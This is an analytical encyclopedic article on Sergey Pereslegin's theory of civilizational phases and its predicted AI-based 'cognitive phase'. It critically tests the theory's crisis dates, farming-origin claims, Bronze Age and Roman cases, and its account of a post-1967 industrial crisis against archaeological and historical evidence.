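# Sergey Pereslegin's theory of civilizational phases and the coming "cognitive phase"

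## Who Pereslegin is and what the theory is built from

Sergey Pereslegin is a Russian futurist, military historian and theorist of science fiction. His theory of civilizational phases divides human history into a few very long phases of development according to how people produce what they live on, whether by hunting and gathering, farming or machine industry. In this theory, no society passes smoothly from one phase to the next, because the old livelihoods fail before the new ones work. Every transition is therefore a catastrophe, and many end in a return to the old way of life. Pereslegin holds that the industrial phase is now breaking down and that a "cognitive phase", based on artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and human-machine systems, may follow it.

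Pereslegin has developed these ideas in Russian for about 25 years, often with co-authors. *The Interwoven World* (Ageev, Gromov and colleagues, 2023), a 24-page conference paper subtitled "The Russian report to the Club of Rome", gives the fullest short statement of them. The Club is an international association of scientists, officials and business people, famous since 1972 for the book *The Limits to Growth*. Pereslegin is one of the paper's six authors. They are listed in Russian alphabetical order, which doesn't show who wrote what, so an idea that appears only in this paper can only be attributed to the group.

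### Career and writings

Well-sourced facts about Pereslegin's early life are scarce. An anonymous web page, *Pereslegin Biography*, says Pereslegin was born in Leningrad, earned a degree in nuclear and particle physics from Leningrad State University, taught at a lyceum, and led the theoretical department of a group called "Design of the Future". The page is a rough translation and cites no sources. The later career is better documented. Photo captions in the RIA Mediabank archive from a symposium called "Inventing the Future" describe Pereslegin as a physicist, sociologist, military historian and science fiction theorist, as head of research at a project called Sociosoft, and as director of the Knowledge Management Center at the International Research Institute of Management Problems. The 2023 paper confirms the link with the institute. Pereslegin's sessions at the symposium covered Russian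 futurology, the creation of fantasy worlds and space technology.

Pereslegin's journal articles range just as widely. Many appeared in *Economic Strategies*, the journal of the Institute of Economic Strategies (INES), where he also has a post. INES's *Author page* lists work on forecasting the ruble, on how states replaced failing military and political leaders in wartime, on Russian legislation as a big data problem, and on the national character of science. A 2021 article proposes estimating a country's capacity for war from its Olympic results, arguing that material resources, population, culture, will and patriotism produce both medals and military strength. This inference is bold, since two outcomes can depend on the same factors in very different proportions. The phase theory relies on similar analogies, above all between the history of life and the history of societies.

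Some of the work is much more practical. Pereslegin (2017) examined how two Russian federal laws, one on strategic planning and one on local self-government, interact. Together they create two streams of information, one down from the federal level and one up from the municipalities, which meet at the regional level. He proposed several schemes for fitting the local strategies into a regional plan.

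The phase theory goes back to 2001, the year Pereslegin and his co-authors give for their hypothesis of a crisis of the industrial phase. An early printed text is "Letters to the Club of Rome", which Pereslegin wrote with N. Y. Yutanov. *The Limits That Choose Us* (2021), Pereslegin's later article on the Club, cites it as published in 2003 in a Russian edition of *World Dynamics* by Jay Forrester, the American engineer whose computer model prepared the way for *The Limits to Growth*. Pereslegin's dispute with the Club therefore began inside one of its founding texts, where the "Letters" take up 86 pages. His longer works are books in Russian, including *Samouchitel igry na mirovoy shakhmatnoy doske* ("Teach Yourself to Play on the World Chessboard"), *Novye karty budushchego* ("New Maps of the Future"), *Opasnaya britva Okkama* ("Occam's Dangerous Razor") and, with Elena Pereslegina, *Dikie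 karty budushchego* ("Wild Cards of the Future").

Much of the 2023 paper is assembled from earlier work. Its account of a crisis in science, for example, follows an article in *Economic Strategies* on the "cognitive limits" of scientific thinking, which had already argued that no human mind can hold all of science and that the scientific outlook contains a fundamental paradox. The economist A. I. Ageev, one of the paper's co-authors, also used "super-challenge", a central term of the paper, as the third of nine headings in a lecture at a Moscow academy in November 2023. His slides, in *The Vitality of the Economy of the Future* (Ageev, 2023), list Pereslegin among their sources.

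In talks and interviews, Pereslegin seems to focus more on current politics than on the long phases, judging by Markku Siira's Finnish summary of his views, *Sergei Pereslegin ja siirtymä suljettuun maailmaan* ("Sergei Pereslegin and the transition to a closed world"). In this summary, an open "Washington–Brussels world" gives way to a closed one, where ideology, law and control replace commerce and free movement. Siira writes that the transition typically lasts 20 to 22 years and would end around 2042, but that it would take almost 200 years if no new driving figures of the stature of Thomas Aquinas or Joan of Arc appear. The 2023 paper gives a longer time scale, with a few years to a few generations for the acute collapse and then usually another 300 to 400 years of depression.

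Siira names no particular lecture, so the summary is only a guide to Pereslegin's general argument. Pereslegin's method, as Siira describes it, is to open up perspectives rather than prove claims, and he compares historical truth to quantum mechanics in that two contradictory readings may both be true. Taken literally, this would make the theory impossible to test against evidence. The papers are easier to test because they make claims about dates, sequences and causes that a historian can check.

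### The 2023 report and the Club of Rome

The six authors presented their paper at the sixth conference on "designing the future", which the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics held in Moscow on 2 and 3 February 2023. Ageev is affiliated with the same two institutes as Pereslegin. V. A. Gromov works at HSE University, N. M. Lukovnikova at the Peter the Great Polytechnic University in St Petersburg, and S. Y. Shilov at St Petersburg University. Elena Pereslegina belongs to a small research group called "Laboratorium RK-39".

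The evidence does not support the official standing that the subtitle suggests. The Russian abstract describes results "presented as a report to the Club of Rome"; the English abstract goes further and refers to "the latest Report to the Club of Rome". Neither the abstracts nor the paper mentions that the Club commissioned, reviewed or accepted the report. It is safest to call it a report that its authors addressed to the Club, and there is only their word that it was delivered.

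Another "Russian report" published in the same year also causes confusion. *Hoping for the Future. A Russian Report to the Club of Rome* (Grinin, Malkov and Korotayev, 2023) introduces *Reconsidering the Limits to Growth*, a 612-page Springer volume. According to its subtitle, the volume is addressed to the Russian Association of the Club of Rome. Victor Sadovnichy led the team of six editors, none of whom co-wrote *The Interwoven World*.

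Pereslegin's group has since enlarged its text into a book, Gromov, Pereslegin, Pereslegina and colleagues (2026), *The Interwoven World: The Cat Has Turned Over*. HSE University's catalogue lists eleven authors, including Yutanov, who co-wrote the "Letters" of 2003, and the keywords include phase crises and the AI super-challenge. The subtitle appears to be a response to *Let the Cat Turn Over*, a book by Alexander King, a founder of the Club, that INES published in Russian in 2012. The catalogue still calls the work a "report to the Club of Rome" and records no endorsement.

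Ageev and colleagues disagree with *The Limits to Growth* more about causes than symptoms. In that book, Donella and Dennis Meadows and their colleagues used a computer model to project population, food, industrial output, resources and pollution to 2100. In most runs, growth overshot what the planet could sustain, and collapse followed. Ageev and colleagues count 22 of the Club of Rome's 57 reports as variations on the theme of a man-made ecological crisis. They accept the general conclusion that humans are driving a mass extinction, but reject the mechanism. In their account, the trouble started long before industry, in the Upper Palaeolithic and probably with the bow, because a reasoning species can prey on or exploit every ecosystem it meets. They expect the disturbance to last for hundreds of thousands of years, which makes it too slow to be more than the background to human history.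 In their view, the urgent dangers are the crisis of the industrial phase, a crisis of scientific thinking, and a crisis of organized society as such.

This reply is only partly successful. The Meadows model did not track extinction, and it projected a collapse within decades. A society can run short of cheap resources or poison its farmland well before changes on a geological time scale matter. The argument about time scales therefore shows at most that mass extinction is a poor guide to the politics of this century, and it does not refute the 1972 forecast.

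The objection to the method is stronger. The paper classes the Club's models as a "world-system approach", which treats the whole Earth as one system, and says such models yield numbers of low accuracy and cannot predict a change in kind. A model whose equations describe an industrial economy will indeed not generate a different sort of economy. But the paper contains no computed model of its own, and its four references are all by King, Aurelio Peccei and Dzhermen Gvishiani, who took part in the Club's beginnings. Readers therefore have to take the paper's own concepts largely on trust.

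The 2021 article was more political. In it, Pereslegin accused the Club of practising "negative geoplanetary architecture". He said it had sought to limit reality instead of enlarging it, and had succeeded. The abstract leaves open whether the Club acted on its own or for interests that wanted to redirect the world's money. The 2023 paper repeats the complaint about limits but not the suspicion about outside interests.

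### The sociosystem and its four processes

Ageev and colleagues replace the world-system with the sociosystem. They define it as humanity seen as a special kind of ecosystem, one that has a chaotic component and, unlike any other, can convert information into other resources, especially food. A human group can get more food from the same territory by learning something new about it, while a wolf pack is limited to what the territory offers.

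Four processes sustain the sociosystem, each defined in terms of information. A village that gathers mushrooms can illustrate all four.

- **Cognition** acquires information. Somebody finds out which mushrooms in the wood are safe.
- **Education** reproduces it. A grandmother shows the children how to tell the safe ones from the poisonous ones, and the knowledge outlives her.
- **Management** distributes it. One person tells each family which slope to search and when to be back.
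- **Production** converts it into something else, in this case a full basket and a dinner.

The definition of "management" is the least familiar of these, since most people associate the word with authority rather than messages. In his 2017 article, Pereslegin treats Russian regional planning as a problem of distributing information, in which one stream comes down, another goes up, and the region has to join them.

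The authors describe a sociosystem as made up of closed, hierarchical local societies. It arose as a biological species' response to the fear of violent death and starvation, and fear still holds it together. The historian Arnold Toynbee saw each civilization as the response to a challenge. The authors extend his idea by arguing that the sociosystem as a whole responds to the one challenge everybody faces, death. They call this a super-challenge, and now add AI as a second. Because the sociosystem obeys the laws of both biological and social evolution, it is full of contradictions and always in some crisis. They think long-term "sustainable development", the goal that the Club of Rome helped popularize, is impossible for it.

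In the theory, the four processes also fail in order when a phase breaks down. Management and production fail first, cognition declines later, and education goes last. In the village, the families would stop coordinating and the baskets would come back empty while the grandmother was still teaching.

The scheme is a useful checklist because it draws attention to schools and research, whereas most accounts of collapse look at harvests and armies. But it is loose as a theory. "Conversion" is a metaphor, since food comes from soil, sunlight and labour, and information changes how much of it people get. The paper proposes no unit for measuring the inputs and outputs. Trade, war and the care of the sick also have no process of their own, so a defender of the scheme would have to divide them among the four.

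### Technological modes

Phases are long and are divided into technological modes. A technological mode (in Russian *uklad*, which some translate as "technological order") is a set of technologies that together dominate production. The 2023 paper counts seven modes in all of history, and a change of mode, like a change of phase, brings a crisis.

The idea has Marxist roots, which Pereslegin acknowledges. In the abstract of his article *Technological Order VI*, he groups the technological order and the phase of development with two Marxist terms, the mode of production and the socio-economic formation, because all of them divide history into successive stages by how people produce. He writes that applying such a scheme to the past is philosophy of history, while applying it to the future is politics, a struggle over markets and very probably war. That description also applies to his own forecasts.

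Pereslegin's numbering of technological modes can confuse readers who know other Russian authors. The economist Sergey Glazyev also writes about technological modes, but he starts counting at the Industrial Revolution because he builds on the long waves of Nikolai Kondratiev, who proposed in the 1920s that capitalist economies rise and fall over roughly half a century. The two schemes correspond approximately as follows.

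| Dominant technologies | Ageev and colleagues | Glazyev |
|---|---|---|
| Making, replacing and storing hand tools | I | not counted |
| The farming cycle; simple and complex mechanisms driven by muscle, water and wind | II and III | not counted |
| Engines, factories, mechanical transport, artificial materials | IV and V | 1 to 5 |
| AI, robotics, additive manufacturing (3D printing), nanomaterials | VI and VII | 6 |

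Both counts place the present at the passage from the fifth mode to the sixth, but this is a coincidence, and Glazyev's claim differs from that of Pereslegin and his co-authors. For Glazyev, the sixth mode is the next in a series of waves that have succeeded one another since the eighteenth century, each within an industrial economy. For Pereslegin and his co-authors, the step from the fifth mode to the sixth is also the boundary between two phases, as significant as the end of the hunting economy. Evidence that a new wave of technology has arrived would support Glazyev's claim but would neither support nor weaken theirs.

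Pereslegin does not always distinguish the two. In Siira's summary, the public version of the theory rests on Kondratiev's cycles of 40 to 60 years, with a fifth wave of consumption, services and finance giving way to a sixth of AI and closed production cycles. The 2023 paper is also inconsistent, listing the fifth mode under the industrial phase but elsewhere calling it "postindustrial". The economists' count is not settled enough to correct it, as Glazyev concedes in *The Modern Theory of Long Waves in Economic Development* that researchers do not agree even on the dates of the waves. Pereslegin and Glazyev also published a model for forecasting the ruble with Ageev and two others in 2022, so the overlap in vocabulary is unsurprising.

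## How phases and the barriers between them work

A phase is the largest unit of human history in the theory. Ageev and colleagues compare it to a geological eon, the longest division of the Earth's past, and compare Marxist socio-economic formations to the eras within an eon. They name five phases, each of which differs from the last in how people produce and how they affect the ecosystems around them.

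| Phase | What defines production | Effect on ecosystems | Technological modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociogenesis | The species and its first societies form; cognition, education, management and production begin | Humans reach the top of their food pyramid | none |
| Archaic | Hunting and gathering, with weapons that kill at a distance | Humans top every food pyramid they come into contact with | I |
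| Traditional | Crops, livestock and trade; metal tools replace stone | Humans reshape ecosystems to suit their needs | II and III |
| Industrial | Engines, factories, mechanical transport, artificial materials | Humans destroy ecosystems and create new ones | IV and V |
| Cognitive (projected) | AI, human-machine systems, robotics, designed materials | Humans design ecosystems to a specification | VI and VII |

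Historians can study only three of the phases and the two passages between them, because the first row concerns human origins and the last is a forecast. The scheme also divides history only by production, so pharaonic Egypt and Charlemagne's Europe belong to the same phase. Grinin (2007), in *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History*, defends periodization as a way of ordering data but warns that every version is simplified and one-sided.

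### The phase barrier

The theory's term "barrier" comes from physics. A potential barrier is like a ridge between two valleys. A ball in one valley has to climb the ridge before it can roll into the other, even if the other valley is lower. For a society, the ridge is the period when the old livelihood no longer feeds people and the new one can't yet.

Their example is the end of hunting. Hunters with long-range weapons damaged the ecosystems they lived from, while the climate was also changing. Hunting yields fell sharply, and people began to go hungry. Farming productive enough to keep a society alive came only much later.

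This argument depends on the order of events. If farming had become productive while hunting still worked, people could have moved gradually from one to the other, and there would have been no barrier to cross.

### The course of a crisis

According to Ageev and colleagues, all social crises have a similar structure and begin in prosperity. Trade expands as far as the transport of the day can reach. They treat this globalization as a sign that a crisis is near, because regions now specialize. A city that once grew its own grain makes bronze goods and buys grain from overseas, so its people eat only while the sea routes stay open. Its elite becomes international. Food, energy and tools go into making luxuries, which very few people accumulate, and social tension rises.

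In the theory, any shock can then start the crisis, whether a war, a drought, a political struggle or a failure of transport. The elite is used to stability and doesn't take the problem seriously. Its modest reserves, above all of food, soon run out, and it can no longer influence events. Revolts destroy the social fabric and the legal order, and marginal groups take power. People from the "barbarian" periphery displace the population of the centre. The theory's term for this is "ethnic degradation", which is a value judgement, as migration alone implies no loss of skill or organization. Finally, society loses key technologies.

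A dark age follows the acute collapse and usually lasts 300 to 400 years, though it can be much shorter. According to the theory, recovery always begins when civilization expands beyond the area of its previous globalization. Examples include Greek colonization after the Bronze Age, the settlement of Western Europe after Rome, and the voyages of discovery after the fourteenth century. The theory's own dates vary more than the usual figure suggests, with Greek colonization coming roughly one to four centuries after the preceding collapse, the settlement of Western Europe three to six, and Columbus less than two.

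Not every crisis produces a new phase. In the theory, the Bronze Age collapse did not, because early and classical antiquity, the periods it separates, had the same technological mode and the same basic level of production. The adoption of iron does not change this classification, because it began before the collapse and finished centuries after it. By this count, only two of the four past collapses from the Mesolithic onwards led to a new phase.

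### The crisis dates

Ageev and colleagues also argue that crises are becoming more frequent. Their list of crises modern humans have faced begins with the eruption of the Toba volcano 73,500 years ago and continues as follows.

| Crisis | Years ago | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Mesolithic catastrophe | 12,700 | 7,700 |
| "Cambrian explosion of civilization" | 5,000 | 1,900 |
| Bronze Age catastrophe | 3,100 | 1,500 |
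| Ancient catastrophe | 1,600 | 900 |
| Fourteenth-century catastrophe | 700 | 700 |
| Twenty-first-century catastrophe | now | |

They calculate that crises came about 30,000 years apart on average over the whole life of the species, and 1,000 years or less apart after the first civilizations. The second figure is too low, since four intervals in 5,000 years average 1,250 years, and only the last two are under 1,000.

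Each interval in the table is shorter than the one before. Five different intervals in random order would line up this way once in 120 times, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the authors chose the events in hindsight. One of those events, the "Cambrian explosion of civilization", is the almost simultaneous appearance of states, social classes and writing in several Neolithic cultures, which is not a collapse. The authors define an evolutionary crisis in the living world as a fall in the combined quantity, diversity and complexity of life, and a sudden rise in complexity is closer to the opposite.

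Without that event, the intervals are 9,600, 1,500, 900 and 700 years, and the probability that they would fall in descending order by chance rises to one in 24. The last interval also depends on the assumption that a catastrophe is happening now, which the rhythm is supposed to help establish. If we remove that interval too, the probability rises to one in six.

Adding an event disrupts the pattern just as much. *Climate, peace, and conflict*, a review of research on climate and violence, describes a drought about 4,200 years ago that coincided with large social changes in several parts of Eurasia. With this drought on the full list, the intervals become 7,700, 800, 1,100, 1,500, 900 and 700 years, and the steady acceleration disappears. The list is presented as containing "at least" these crises, so such additions can't be ruled out, and a handful of dates chosen this way can't show a rhythm.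 Historians also know far more about recent millennia than about early ones, so crises would seem to become more frequent even if their true rate had never changed.

### Hunger and the origin of farming

The date of the Mesolithic catastrophe has better support. In *Large scale and regional demographic responses to climatic changes in Europe*, Schmidt, Gehlen and colleagues (2025) estimate that the population of the regions they studied fell by about half in the Younger Dryas, a cold period that began 12,700 years ago. They used evidence from 1,788 archaeological sites to map the areas where sites cluster, and estimated the territory of a single group from the distances over which people carried stone. They then calculated how many groups each area held and multiplied by an average group size of 42.5 people.

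This was a real crisis for a hunting society, but it does not show the transition to farming. Schmidt and colleagues link the decline to cold and eastward movement, and farming later reached Europe from the Near East. They also note that a much earlier cold period had reduced Europe's population to a third, and farming did not follow.

People in the Near East were already harvesting wild cereals during a warm, humid period more than a thousand years before the cold came. Abdo, Palomo Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*, examined the polish on twelve Natufian stone sickle blades under a microscope and compared it with the wear on modern replicas. Most of the blades had been used to cut wild cereals, some for more than 20 hours. There is no sign that the people who made them planted anything.

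The evidence also doesn't clearly show that the cold turned the Natufians into farmers. Rosen and Rivera-Collazo (2012) argue that a "failure of foraging" doesn't fit the scarce evidence for Natufian cultivation, and they describe these foragers as resilient. *Form and Function of Early Neolithic Bifacial Stone Tools* dates real agricultural systems in the region to 8550 BC and later, about 2,400 years after the cold began. The 2023 paper is therefore right that productive farming came much later. But the delay was not a continuous famine, since for roughly the last 1,000 of those years the climate was warmer and wetter again and people were building larger, more permanent settlements.

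Evidence from other continents also suggests that hunger did not lead people to start farming. Researchers at Colorado State University and Washington University modelled how the environment affects population density among recent foragers, then applied the model to climates of the past 21,000 years. *On the origins of agriculture, researchers uncover new clues* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2018) reports that in all 12 centres where farming began, conditions were improving at the time and the land could support denser populations. The researchers suggest that better conditions gave people the freedom to experiment. The model estimates how many people the land could support, not how well they ate, so it can't rule out local shortages.

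In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, the economist Matranga (2024) proposes that seasonal scarcity led to farming, without any failure of hunting. Changes in the Earth's orbit made the seasons more extreme, so wild food became plentiful in one part of the year and scarce in another. Some bands responded by storing food, which meant staying near their stores. Settled life then made it easier to invent farming.

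Matranga models a band that can use a hill and a valley. If it settles on the hill and stores food, it eats 1 unit in summer and 1 in winter. If it moves, it eats 1 + σ in summer and 1 − σ + γ in winter, where σ measures how extreme the seasons are and γ is the extra winter food in the valley. The model assumes that a hungry winter hurts more than a summer feast helps, so the band does better to settle when

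(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. The mobile band eats 1.5 units in summer and 0.6 in winter, or 2.1 in total. The settled band eats only 2, but settling is better because the product of its summer and winter food is 1, compared with 0.9 for the mobile band. People give up some food to avoid the bad season, so settling doesn't require a general collapse of hunting.

The archaeology fits this model fairly well. Matranga makes four predictions about each of seven independent origins of farming, such as that people stored food before they farmed, and the evidence supports 22 of the 28. In Mesoamerica, however, some cultivation came before both settlement and storage, so the order of events was not the same everywhere.

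Pereslegin and his co-authors could point to other findings. *Uncooling the planet* suggests that the loss of large mammals may have given people more reason to try cultivation. Weitzel and Codding's *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016) found that the region's population rose significantly in the thousand years before people domesticated plants there, which could have put pressure on wild food. But such pressure doesn't reliably lead to farming. *Isotopic evidence of high reliance on plant food* shows that foragers at Taforalt in Morocco, like the Natufians, ate large amounts of wild plants and had become more settled, yet North Africa did not develop its own farming in the same way.

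The strongest evidence for a barrier comes from the skeletons of the first farmers. These farmers were shorter than hunter-gatherers and had more joint disease, which suggests that they worked harder and ate less. The move to farming did cause hardship, but much of it came after people had changed their way of life. The evidence does not support a general rule that hunger comes first and farming is the eventual escape from it, which is the order in the 2023 paper.

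### The Bronze Age and Rome

The Bronze Age collapse fits the first part of the crisis sequence well. The kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean depended on long-distance trade, which *First evidence of bronze production in the Iron Age I southern Levant* notes some scholars call an early form of globalization. Texts from before and around 1200 BC mention grain shortages and famine. In *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, Manning and colleagues report a drought as the Hittite empire in Anatolia fell. Raids and the destruction of towns followed across the region, and writing disappeared from Greece.

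The middle of the sequence has less support. Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, a review of a book by the archaeologist Eric Cline, lists drought, earthquakes, famine, disease and invasion as the causes, but not luxury spending or a complacent elite. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience* treats drought in Greece as one factor alongside migration, unstable trade and earthquakes. The 2023 paper allows for any trigger, so these causes don't contradict it, but they leave open whether the elite's behaviour, which the theory relies on most, mattered much.

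The societies also fared very differently, and Manning and colleagues stress that the collapse was "by no means universal". Egypt survived but withdrew from the southern Levant, while Phoenician traders prospered. Bronze-making continued in the southern Levant, where workshops used copper from the Arabah valley, between modern Israel and Jordan. Copper producers in the valley gained from the upheaval.

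The length of the dark age is about right for Greece. NewSouth Books' *After 1177 B.C* describes four centuries between the collapse and the Greek revival, marked by the first Olympic Games in 776 BC. But iron and the alphabet spread in the meantime, and The Past's *After 1177 BC* reports Cline's view that this was a time of innovation and regeneration rather than the "Dark Age" of older histories. Cline still accepts that there was a collapse. Writing for ASOR, an American society for archaeological research, he warns that words such as "transition" can hide the suffering. He also warns that sweeping statements about the recovery don't work, and a single sequence for all crises is such a statement.

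Rome is a harder case for the theory. *Structural Divergence of the Roman–Byzantine Trade Network, 0–1453 CE* (2026) describes three views of what happened to the economy. Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that the western collapse was a catastrophe, visible in the decline of everyday goods. Michael McCormick finds that exchange continued and adapted to new political conditions. Chris Wickham sees the decisive change as the shift from an economy of imperial taxes and redistribution to local subsistence. The 2023 paper's argument depends on something close to Ward-Perkins's view, which historians have not settled on.

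Its claim about fragile trade networks has some support. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* (2026) uses a computer model of Roman transport to count closed loops in the eastern trade network between AD 0 and 400. A loop gives goods a second route if one fails. The network recovered from the wars and coups of the third century, but around 310 it lost many of these loops and never regained them. Trade continued, but it was less protected against further shocks.

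Yet this half of the empire outlasted the west by 977 years. The west, which fell in the fifth century, had weaker, more local trade that relied more on the army and administration. If dense trade were the main source of danger, the east should have fallen first. Dependence on a state that could no longer pay or protect its people seems to explain the west's fall better than globalization does.

### From the fourteenth century to the factory

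The 2023 paper is inconsistent about which of these events were phase crises. Its introduction lists two before the present one, the Mesolithic crisis and the ancient crisis. Later, Ageev and colleagues include the ancient crisis among three crises of the traditional phase, along with the Bronze Age collapse and the fourteenth-century crisis, and say that the fourteenth-century crisis led to the industrial phase. The passages are compatible if the fall of Rome was a phase crisis that ended in a return to the old phase. But that reading doesn't explain why the introduction omits the fourteenth-century crisis, the only one they connect with the start of the industrial phase.

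The connection has to span about four centuries, from the Black Death of the 1340s to the first factories of the eighteenth century. *Exploring Phenomenological Models for Societal and Technological Transitions of the Neolithic Revolution* (LePoire, 2023) describes some of the links. The plague made workers scarce, which helped a labour market to form. Loans, shares and insurance paid for trading ships, and merchants moved from luxuries to bulk goods such as wood, fish and salt. They reinvested their profits in ports and more ships.

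However, LePoire also writes that the industrial revolution "unfolded over a millennium". If so, it began centuries before the plague, which sped it up or redirected it.

A defender can best reply with the theory's own timetable. A dark age of 300 to 400 years that began in the early fourteenth century would end between about 1620 and 1720. Ageev and colleagues say that the present "J-epoch", their name for a period of exponential growth, is more than 300 years old, and they link industry closely with science from the seventeenth century. On this reading, the theory should lead us to expect the long delay. The old order broke down in the fourteenth century, the voyages of discovery opened new territory, and industrial growth began once the recovery was complete.

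This works for the dates, though it makes the Europe of printing presses and ocean trade part of a dark age. It does not fit the idea of a barrier, which requires the old livelihood to fail before the new one works. The Black Death killed people but left the fields, so the survivors had more land each. Europeans went on living mainly from farming until industry could employ them, and the countryside fed the early factory towns. A defender could give up that requirement and claim only that a severe crisis weakens old institutions and lets new ones form. LePoire's account of the labour market supports this weaker claim, but it makes the crisis one cause among several, so a society might reach a new phase without a catastrophe.

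## The crisis of the industrial phase since 1967

Pereslegin's main concern is the crisis he believes is happening now. Ageev and colleagues draw it as a curve of civilization's level of development over time. The curve passes through two zones of social, political and economic turbulence, one from 1967 to 1973 and another that began in 2001, and breaks in 2020.

### From the Moon race to the personal computer

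In this account, societies developed after the Second World War by learning to use more and more energy and power. Aircraft became jet-powered, transcontinental and finally supersonic, and people began to fly into space.

Pereslegin's theory dates the turbulence that followed by two Arab–Israeli wars, the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973. In this account, warfare changed between the two from an "industrial" form based on tanks and aircraft to a "post-industrial" one based on anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles. The same six years included the Moon landing, the first flights of the supersonic airliners Tu-144 and Concorde, a surge of natural and industrial disasters, and the publication of *The Limits to Growth*.

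An energy crisis followed the 1973 war. Ageev and colleagues blame it for the end of the great ocean liners and of supersonic passenger travel. They place the end of the gold standard and a sharp slowdown in space exploration in the same period. Civilization then turned from technology to ecology. Work on energy and engines slowed, and the doctrine of sustainable development took shape. Scientists began to study "nuclear winter" and to attribute past extinctions to asteroid impacts.

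The personal computer, the internet, mobile phones and satellite navigation then shifted civilization's focus from ecology to information. In Pereslegin's theory, this turn was welcome because it meant development again, though of a different kind from that of the 1950s and 1960s. It also brought elements of the next phase into society, which in this view makes the coming crisis constructive.

Several of these events came before the energy crisis, so it can't have caused them. The United States stopped converting dollars into gold in August 1971, and the major currencies were floating by March 1973, months before the Yom Kippur War. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973. Cunard retired the liners *Queen Mary* and *Queen Elizabeth* in 1967 and 1968 because passengers had moved to jets, and NASA's share of the US federal budget peaked in 1966. Most of these events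 still fall between 1967 and 1973, which supports the idea that something changed in those years.

The choice of events is a bigger problem. The authors say that they find the limits of the turbulence by analysing series of events, and that the two wars mark these limits "conveniently", but they give no rule for which events count and no figures for the surge of disasters. Their account of the curve goes from the internet to 2001 without mentioning the collapse of the Soviet Union, although male life expectancy in Russia fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Such an omission needs a justification in a Russian theory of civilizational crisis, and it suggests that the authors knew the shape of the curve before they chose the events.

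### What the vertical axis measures

Measuring the curve would answer this objection, but Ageev and colleagues give no values for its vertical axis. They say the axis can be interpreted in different ways, such as the share of innovative industries in gross domestic product. They prefer the "area" of a "balance" between the standard, quality and meaning of life, modelled on the balance of quantity, diversity and complexity that they use for living nature. They add that the three components must be dimensionless, meaning numbers without units.

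They don't give a formula. A common way to turn three quantities into an area is to mark them on three axes spread evenly around a point and join the marks into a triangle. If *a* is the standard of living, *b* its quality and *c* its meaning, the area is proportional to

ab + bc + ca.

Suppose all three components start at 1, so their sum is 3. If the standard of living rises by half and quality falls by 30%, the sum rises to 3.2, which counts as an advance for civilization. If quality is instead scored on a scale where it starts at 3, the same two changes lower the sum from 5 to 4.6, which counts as a decline. People's lives are the same in both cases. Removing the units is therefore not enough, because the direction of the curve can depend on how the components are scaled.

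Meaning is even harder to measure, since the authors don't suggest how to score it. Without a scale and data, the curve only illustrates their judgement about the period, which may be sound but can't serve as evidence for the theory.

### The forecast of 2001

The theory's best claim to predictive success concerns the start of the turbulence in 2001. Ageev and colleagues say that their hypothesis of a phase crisis, put forward that spring, predicted that the period would open with a crisis in the innovative sectors of the economy (the dot-com crisis) and a sharp change in the character of terrorist war. The attacks of 11 September came a few months later.

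The prediction about the economy, written in spring 2001, deserves little credit because newspapers were already reporting the dot-com crisis. The Nasdaq index, which is dominated by technology companies, had peaked in March 2000 and lost more than half its value by the end of March 2001.

The prediction about terrorism would be more impressive, although a new kind of terrorism was already reasonable to expect, since al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000. The forecast deserves more credit if it said that terrorists would attack the centre of the world economy than if it said only that terrorism would change. The 2023 paper neither quotes the forecast nor gives a reference for it, so the claim rests on an assertion made 22 years later. The original text would also show what else was predicted, which matters because a forecaster who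 names many dangers will be right about some of them.

For the years after 2001, the text lists rising tension in nearly every region, a retreat from globalization towards sanctions, and a growing risk of economic stagnation. This description is fair, but it dates from 2023, when sanctions on Russia were already central to world politics.

### 2020 and the "closed world"

Ageev and colleagues say that civilization "apparently" passed a point of no return in 2020. In their account, the pandemic broke the curve by sharply lowering the quality of life, as governments in effect abolished many constitutional rights, tourism almost collapsed, and aviation, other transport and globalized supply chains suffered. These losses matter greatly to the theory, which expects a specialized world economy to fail when its transport links do. They also see the pandemic as an early form of the crisis of organized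 society, because fear held people together. They call the reaction "coronavirus hysteria" and say that every mistaken decision by the authorities rested on the advice of doctors and virologists.

Their account of the broken curve doesn't mention the dead. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Governments had reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for those years. The larger figure includes indirect deaths, such as those of patients whom overloaded hospitals couldn't treat. The omission is odd because the theory treats death as the challenge to which all human society responds. If people gave up freedoms in 2020 because they feared dying, the size of the danger is part of the explanation.

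According to Siira's summary, Pereslegin calls the pandemic above all an "information-psychological operation" and considers the virus a fairly small threat compared with earlier ones such as the Spanish flu or the Hong Kong flu. Siira reports no evidence of such an operation. The comparison holds for the Spanish flu of 1918, which killed perhaps 50 million people when the world's population was much smaller, but not for the Hong Kong flu of 1968, which killed an estimated one to four million. The death toll of 2020 and 2021 also occurred despite lockdowns, so it doesn't show how many people the virus would have killed without them.

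The political argument is stronger. Earlier pandemics had not led to a worldwide quarantine, and Pereslegin concludes that governments learned they could cancel the basic freedoms of the industrial age with a single decision and keep their legitimacy. He expects emergency rule to become permanent, and calls the use of medical reasons in place of democratic ones "medical fascism" or "solidarism". In his view, the pandemic thus speeds up the move to a closed world of borders, surveillance and state control, which Siira traces to the financial crisis of 2008 and the conflicts of the 2010s. Pereslegin also fears a famine that could kill four to five billion people, about half of humanity, because green energy policy leaves less energy for making fertilizer and the culling of livestock leaves less manure. Siira gives no calculation for this figure.

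Later events do not look like a point of no return. Most governments had lifted their lockdowns by the time the six authors presented their paper in February 2023. According to UN Tourism, international tourist arrivals in 2024 were back to 99% of their 2019 level, so the sector the authors describe as practically destroyed recovered within five years. Pereslegin could answer that trust in open trade has not recovered as tourism has, and the spread of sanctions gives him some support. But that claim would be about politics and trade, and the curve would need to include a measure of them that can show whether the change is permanent.

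### J-epochs and the limits of growth

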